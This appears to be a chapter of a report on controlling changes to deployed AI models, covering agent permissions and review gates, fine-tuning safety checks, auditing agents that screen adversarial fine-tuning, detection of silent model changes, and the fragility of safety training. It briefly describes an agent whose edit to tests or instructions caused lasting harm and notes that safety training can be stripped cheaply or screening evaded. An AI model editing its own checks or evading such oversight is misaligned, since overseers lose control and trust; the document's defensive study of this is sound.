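In October 2026, Google reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure measures human involvement in making changes, not in approving them. Someone can steer an agent with one sentence and never read the resulting code carefully, and the other 12% of changes may still have been reviewed before they went live.

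An agent should have its own account, so that the record shows which changes it made, and it should never hold an approver's key. If an engineer tells an agent to shorten the assistant's prompt, the engineer should count as the proposer, and other people should approve the edit. Otherwise, one person could both propose and approve the change. A second agent can look for mistakes, but if it runs on the same model as the first, it may well miss the same ones.

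Agents that can edit tests or standing instructions need particularly tight limits, because one such edit caused lasting harm in the experiment that Pu and colleagues describe. The support company could let an agent draft changes to the assistant's wording but block it from editing the tests, the list of approvers or its own permissions. If models soon do most security work, as OpenAI expects, they may also maintain the gate, which would make this separation harder to keep.

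Human review is already a bottleneck. A study of more than 700 software firms found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code firms produced but not the amount of software they shipped (summarised in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software*, 2026). Review requests nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer, according to a French report on the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

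Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent workday is also eight hours, a researcher who spent two of their eight hours reviewing would have about five minutes to check each hour of agent work.

Reading a random sample of changes helps catch common faults. Suppose agents make 400 changes a month and reviewers read 40. If ten of the 400 are bad, the reviewers have about a two-in-three chance of reading at least one. If only one is bad, they have a 90% chance of missing it, and one bad change is enough for sabotage. Reviewers should therefore read every change that affects permissions, payments, customer data or the gate, and sample the rest.

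When nobody reads a change, the approver is approving the limits on what the agent could touch, the tests its work had to pass and the company's ability to undo it. The signed statement should make that clear. The support company could ask each approver to record "I read the whole change", "I read a sample" or "I relied on the tests". If something later goes wrong, investigators will know whether a person missed the fault or nobody looked. If approvers relied on the tests for almost every refund-tool change, managers can slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

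## Changes made by customers, suppliers and downstream developers

The support company can enforce its release gate because it tests the assistant, approves changes and controls the serving system. Often, different organisations do these jobs. A customer may fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, a supplier may change the model that another company's product uses, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Any of them may change the model without having seen the earlier tests or told the organisation that ran them.

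### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads training data, and the provider runs the training and serves the result. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect the data, test the finished model and refuse to run it.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

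Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud supports supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own models, several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. AWS also announced reinforcement fine-tuning for open models from OpenAI and Qwen in February 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) let customers train OpenAI's o4-mini from more of its regions and at lower prices. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines, opened to everyone in December 2025. Tinker trains open models such as Kimi K2. Claude 3 Haiku and o4-mini are well behind their makers' best models, which limits the harm a bad fine-tune of either could do.

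Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, describes checks before and after training. Before training, an automatic filter scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the fine-tuning job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, another program holds simulated conversations with the model. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer can't deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds.

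OpenAI tests a customer's fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass threshold, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. It blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category and tells the customer which categories the model failed. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* mentions an optional evaluation that the customer sets up, and AWS's list of models mentions no safety check. Google and AWS may run checks that they don't describe in those documents.

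A customer shouldn't treat a pass as approval of its product. None of the listed categories covers flattery, invented refund rules or sending a shopper somebody else's parcel details. With a fixed threshold, a model can also pass after becoming much worse than the original. If the threshold were 5% and the original model failed 0.5% of the examples, fine-tuning could raise the failure rate ninefold, to 4.5%, without triggering a block. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

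The provider's check can also change. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that OpenAI's check had started rejecting a version of GPT-4.1 mini they were training to plan data analyses. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A customer that relies on regular fine-tuning therefore needs to keep its last approved model running until the new one has passed.

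### Automated audits of fine-tuning jobs

Testing every fine-tuned model with the same harmful questions ignores differences in their training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) instead used an AI agent that could investigate anything suspicious it found. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and adapt a benchmark of 330 harmful requests to each fine-tuning job. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10.

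The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tuned models. Eight were harmful, though basic moderation of their training data had found nothing wrong, and five were meant to be harmless. The table shows the share of audits of the harmful models that raised an alarm, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of the other five.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
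|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% |
| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% |

When the agent could question both models as well as read the data, it detected 20.3%, slightly less than with the data alone. Adding the standard benchmark raised the rate to 35.6%, and letting the agent adapt the benchmark to what it had read raised it to 47.7%. The exact figures are unreliable because the five harmless models had only 100 audits between them. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means one audit, and a single high rating can move the threshold a long way, which probably explains the odd drop to 4.2%. The agents in the last two rows were equally good overall at rating harmful models above harmless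 ones; both had an AUROC of 0.811.

Pooling audits improved detection. Egler and colleagues had another agent read the results of ten audits, each based only on the training data and questions to the models, and investigate further if necessary. This agent detected 49.4% of the harmful models without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. However, zero false alarms in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is larger still because those audits covered only five models.

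Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alarms will be false if malicious jobs are rare enough. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them malicious. An auditor that matched the best single-agent result would catch five or six of the ten and also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in 20 would be malicious. The provider should therefore have a person review each flagged job before blocking it.

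Some of the false alarms were reasonable, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the auditor sometimes noticed this in models whose makers meant no harm. A provider therefore has to decide whether it is looking for bad intentions or for unsafe models. The support company would want to know if its model had become unsafe, even if nobody suspected the company of bad intentions.

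Newer models than Sonnet 4 would probably make better auditors, but a capable attacker can still evade this kind of screening.

### When a supplier retires or changes a model

A company that rents a model can often choose a *fixed version*, whose name is supposed to always refer to the same model. OpenAI puts a date in such names, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The customer can then usually choose when to move to a newer model, until the supplier retires the old one.

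OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get only about two weeks. All these periods can be shorter if safety or legal compliance requires it. GPT-5 got six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the difference.

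When a provider retires a model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. A customer that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI from January 6 and will lose its existing fine-tuned model on January 14. It has to find another provider, fine-tune an open model, or test whether a newer model can do the task with only a prompt.

Three months isn't long for such a move. If the support company needs four weeks to prepare and fine-tune a replacement, two to test it, one for a shadow run, two for a canary release and one for an A/B test, it will use ten of its 13 weeks. If the canary release fails in the ninth week, the company won't have time to start again. Six months would allow a second attempt. The company should also finish early enough to keep the old model available for a few weeks after the full release, because it can't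 roll back to a model that its supplier has shut down.

Before the shutdown date, the company should run the old model several times on all its test prompts and save the answers, which can serve as a fixed baseline until the refund policy changes. It should also keep its tests on its own systems, because a vendor's testing service can close too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could build and store evaluations, to close on November 30, 2026.

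A contract can protect a customer better than a published policy, which the supplier may revise. The support company could ask for:

- a named version whose numerical precision, filters and serving settings are fixed too, or at least notice when they change;
- a minimum period in which it can run the old and new versions side by side;
- prompt notice of faults that affect the quality of answers, like the three that Anthropic traced to its serving software in 2025.

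A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It can protect itself by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready, which would also help during an outage.

### Detecting a silent change

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its answers to coding problems that would run without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

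The study was weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, though many people read it as proof. The coding result was largely due to formatting, because the June version often put markers around its code that stopped it from running. This would still have broken any product that ran the answers without removing the markers. The two versions had dated names, so a customer who had chosen the March version could have kept it for a time. But a model can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with "deepseek-chat". Microsoft, which sells monitoring tools, warns that the models underlying agents are updated continuously and that these updates can shift an agent's style and reasoning. It argues that testing only before release is therefore not enough.

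A customer can look for silent changes by sending the same prompts every day with the same settings. The most useful prompts are those to which the model's answers vary. Suppose it answers "yes" to one of them 60% of the time. If the customer sends that prompt 400 times in each of two weeks, chance alone will often produce a difference of several points, and a difference must reach about seven points to be significant at the 5% level. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,500 requests a week.

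Some providers also report the probability the model gave each likely next word. The company can then read the 60% from a single request, give or take small variations in the arithmetic, so a few requests may be enough to notice a fall to 58%. Timothée Chauvin and colleagues developed this idea in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Their test detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

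If the provider doesn't report probabilities, the company can compare whole answers. Let S(A, A) be the average similarity between two answers from last week, S(B, B) the same for this week, and S(A, B) the average similarity between an answer from last week and one from this week. The difference between the weeks is

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

If the model hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. With similarities of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.52, D is 0.18. To see whether chance could explain a value this high, the company shuffles the answers between the two weeks 1,000 times and recalculates D each time. If only three shuffles give 0.18 or more, the model or the software around it has almost certainly changed.

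Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to compare hosted copies of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Nobody outside the provider has the weights of a closed model, so a customer can only compare the model's current answers with its past ones.

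A daily test at the 5% level would give a false alarm about every 20 days. At the 0.1% level, it would give one about every 1,000 days. A real alarm shows only that something has changed, so the company would then need to rerun the regression tests to find out whether the change matters. Small or occasional faults may not raise an alarm. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have reached about three in every 400.

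### Models with public weights

A supplier can at least answer a customer's questions about its own model. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, retrain them or combine them with another model, and publish the result without telling the developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer gives up the ability to monitor how each downloaded copy is used, limit or withdraw access to it, investigate abuse, repair its safeguards or shut it down.

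The original developer's approval doesn't cover a modified model, because the developer tested different weights. Toh and Jain cite studies in which researchers removed safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. People who mean no harm can also weaken safety training when they modify a model, as public fine-tunes of Llama showed. Few of them use enough compute to take on the provider's duties under the EU's rules.

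Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. They accept that open weights have large benefits for less capable models, such as private use, research, independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages. But they slightly overstate the case for closed models when they write that a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model. Egler and colleagues' best auditor missed more than two in five such attacks. Hosting helps mainly because the provider can still act when it does find a problem.

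A developer can estimate how dangerous others could make a model by fine-tuning it before publishing the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version didn't reach the "High" level in its risk framework. Such a test gives a much better basis for deciding whether to publish weights than a test of the unmodified model. But it can underestimate the risk if the developer doesn't fine-tune the model well, and later training methods may make the same model more dangerous.

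If the support company downloads a fine-tuned Llama from a stranger, it should treat that model as a new base model and give it a Level 3 review. The name "Llama" and Meta's published test results are useful background, but the company can only learn how the downloaded files behave by testing them.

### Tamper-resistant training

*Tamper-resistant training* tries to make a model's safeguards keep working after someone modifies the model. One approach simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning is less effective.

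Qi and colleagues evaluated several defences of this kind and found that attackers could get round them by adapting their methods, according to a paper by Bakman and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Defences against attack often fail this way, and a researcher who tests one only against the attacks it was designed for will usually overestimate how well it works.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering also suits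 a narrow body of facts better than a general habit such as honesty, which a developer can't protect by deleting documents.

No method can make open weights impossible to retrain, since an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model anyway. Developers should therefore report how much data, time and money it took to defeat a safeguard, and how hard the testers tried.

### Hair-Trigger Alignment

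Tamper resistance concerns people who try to break a model. Bakman and colleagues ask whether tests can show that it will survive an ordinary update. They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request x and an unacceptable answer y, and give two definitions for a model f with weights θ:

- The model is *statically aligned* if f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. In other words, it never gives a forbidden answer.
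- The model is *robustly aligned* for a dataset V if it still never gives a forbidden answer after one training step on V, which changes its weights to θ − α∇L(θ; V), for any step size α.

The second definition includes the first, because a step of size zero leaves the model unchanged. It is strict in that it covers every step size, including impractical ones. But it is also weak, because it covers only one step, and real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands.

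The theorem applies to any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. It proves that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no test of a model's outputs can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions.

Two models can behave identically now but respond differently to training because their weights differ. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3, turns every input x into 6x. A model with weights of 1 and 6 does the same, so nobody can tell the two apart by testing their outputs. Suppose both are then trained for one step towards an output of 7 for an input of 1, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The first model's weights become 2.03 and 3.02, so it multiplies its input by about 6.13. The second model's weights become 1.06 and 6.01, so it multiplies its input by about 6.37. A large language model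 has billions of weights, which leaves far more room for such hidden differences.

Bakman and colleagues also showed that the effect can be severe in real language models. They deliberately built a fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B, which answered safely on 95% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, it answered safely on 9%. The ordinary Llama stayed at about 97% after the same step. A step on school mathematics problems, by contrast, lowered the fragile version's score only to 92%.

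### What follows from the theorem

The theorem shows that fragile models can exist, but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces them. The two ordinary models they tested changed little after a single step, which is mild evidence that extreme fragility is rare. They suggest that weaker forms, such as misalignment after several harmless updates, may occur naturally, which fits other researchers' findings on refusals after ordinary fine-tuning.

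The theorem also applies only to predictions based on the model's current answers. Anyone who can train a copy of the model can apply the planned update to it and test the result. This solves most of the problem for the support company, which controls its own fine-tuning. A fall from 95% to 9% would be obvious from a few dozen harmful requests. The company has to repeat its safety tests after every update, however harmless the data look, and the tests still have to cover the behaviour that changed.

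Retesting is harder when somebody else makes the update. If a supplier changes a hosted model without notice, customers are exposed to any problems this causes until one of their own checks detects them. The developer of an open model may never learn that somebody else has updated it.

Such a developer can fine-tune copies of its model on several popular datasets before release, test each copy and publish the results. This would reveal some fragile models, although a good result after training on Alpaca doesn't guarantee a good result after training on a hospital's private records. The developer can also publish its safety tests, with instructions for running and grading them, so that whoever trains on those records can test the model they intend to use.
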